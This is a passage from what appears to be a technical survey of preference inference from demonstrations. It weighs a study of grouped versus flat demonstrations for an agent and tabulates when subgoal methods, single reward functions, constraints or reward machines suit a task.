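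The results for individual tasks further weaken the case for grouping. The grouped demonstrations helped the agent pass six tasks that it had failed without a demonstration, but the flat list helped with the same six. The two extra passes with grouping were on tasks that the agent passed without a demonstration and failed only with the flat list. Grouping may therefore prevent some confusion, but Xing and colleagues would need more tasks to show it. The headings also contain words that the flat list lacks, so the benefit may not come from the grouping alone.

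More importantly for preference inference, the study measured whether the agent completed its tasks, not whether the groups matched what the user was trying to achieve. The program that made the groups did not infer goals. Good headings can help an agent follow instructions even if the user never thought of the task in those stages.

### Choosing between them

The table combines these comparisons with the earlier results. Some of the recommendations are based on a single study or on reasoning from the models, so they are starting points for choosing a method.

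| Condition | Approach it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A person finishes one errand and starts another, and the state does not record progress | Subgoals | A stationary reward cannot change its recommendation on a later visit to the same state |
| There are few goals and few recordings | Subgoals | A few target states take little data to identify |
| The recording is long and visits many different states | Single reward function | BNIRL has to solve an MDP for each candidate subgoal |
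| The person weighs comfort, noise or risk against distance | Single reward function with suitable features | A few weights can express the trade-off and apply it in new places |
| The activity has no end point, such as steady running | Single reward function | There is nothing to divide into subgoals |
| A strict rule applies during only part of the task | Subgoals with constraints | The rule can begin and end with a segment |
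| The order matters in some places, or there are several ways to succeed | Reward machines or programs, such as those in *Rational Inverse Reasoning* | They can state the order and the alternatives directly |
| The map omits an obstacle | Neither | Both can mistake a forced detour for a preference |
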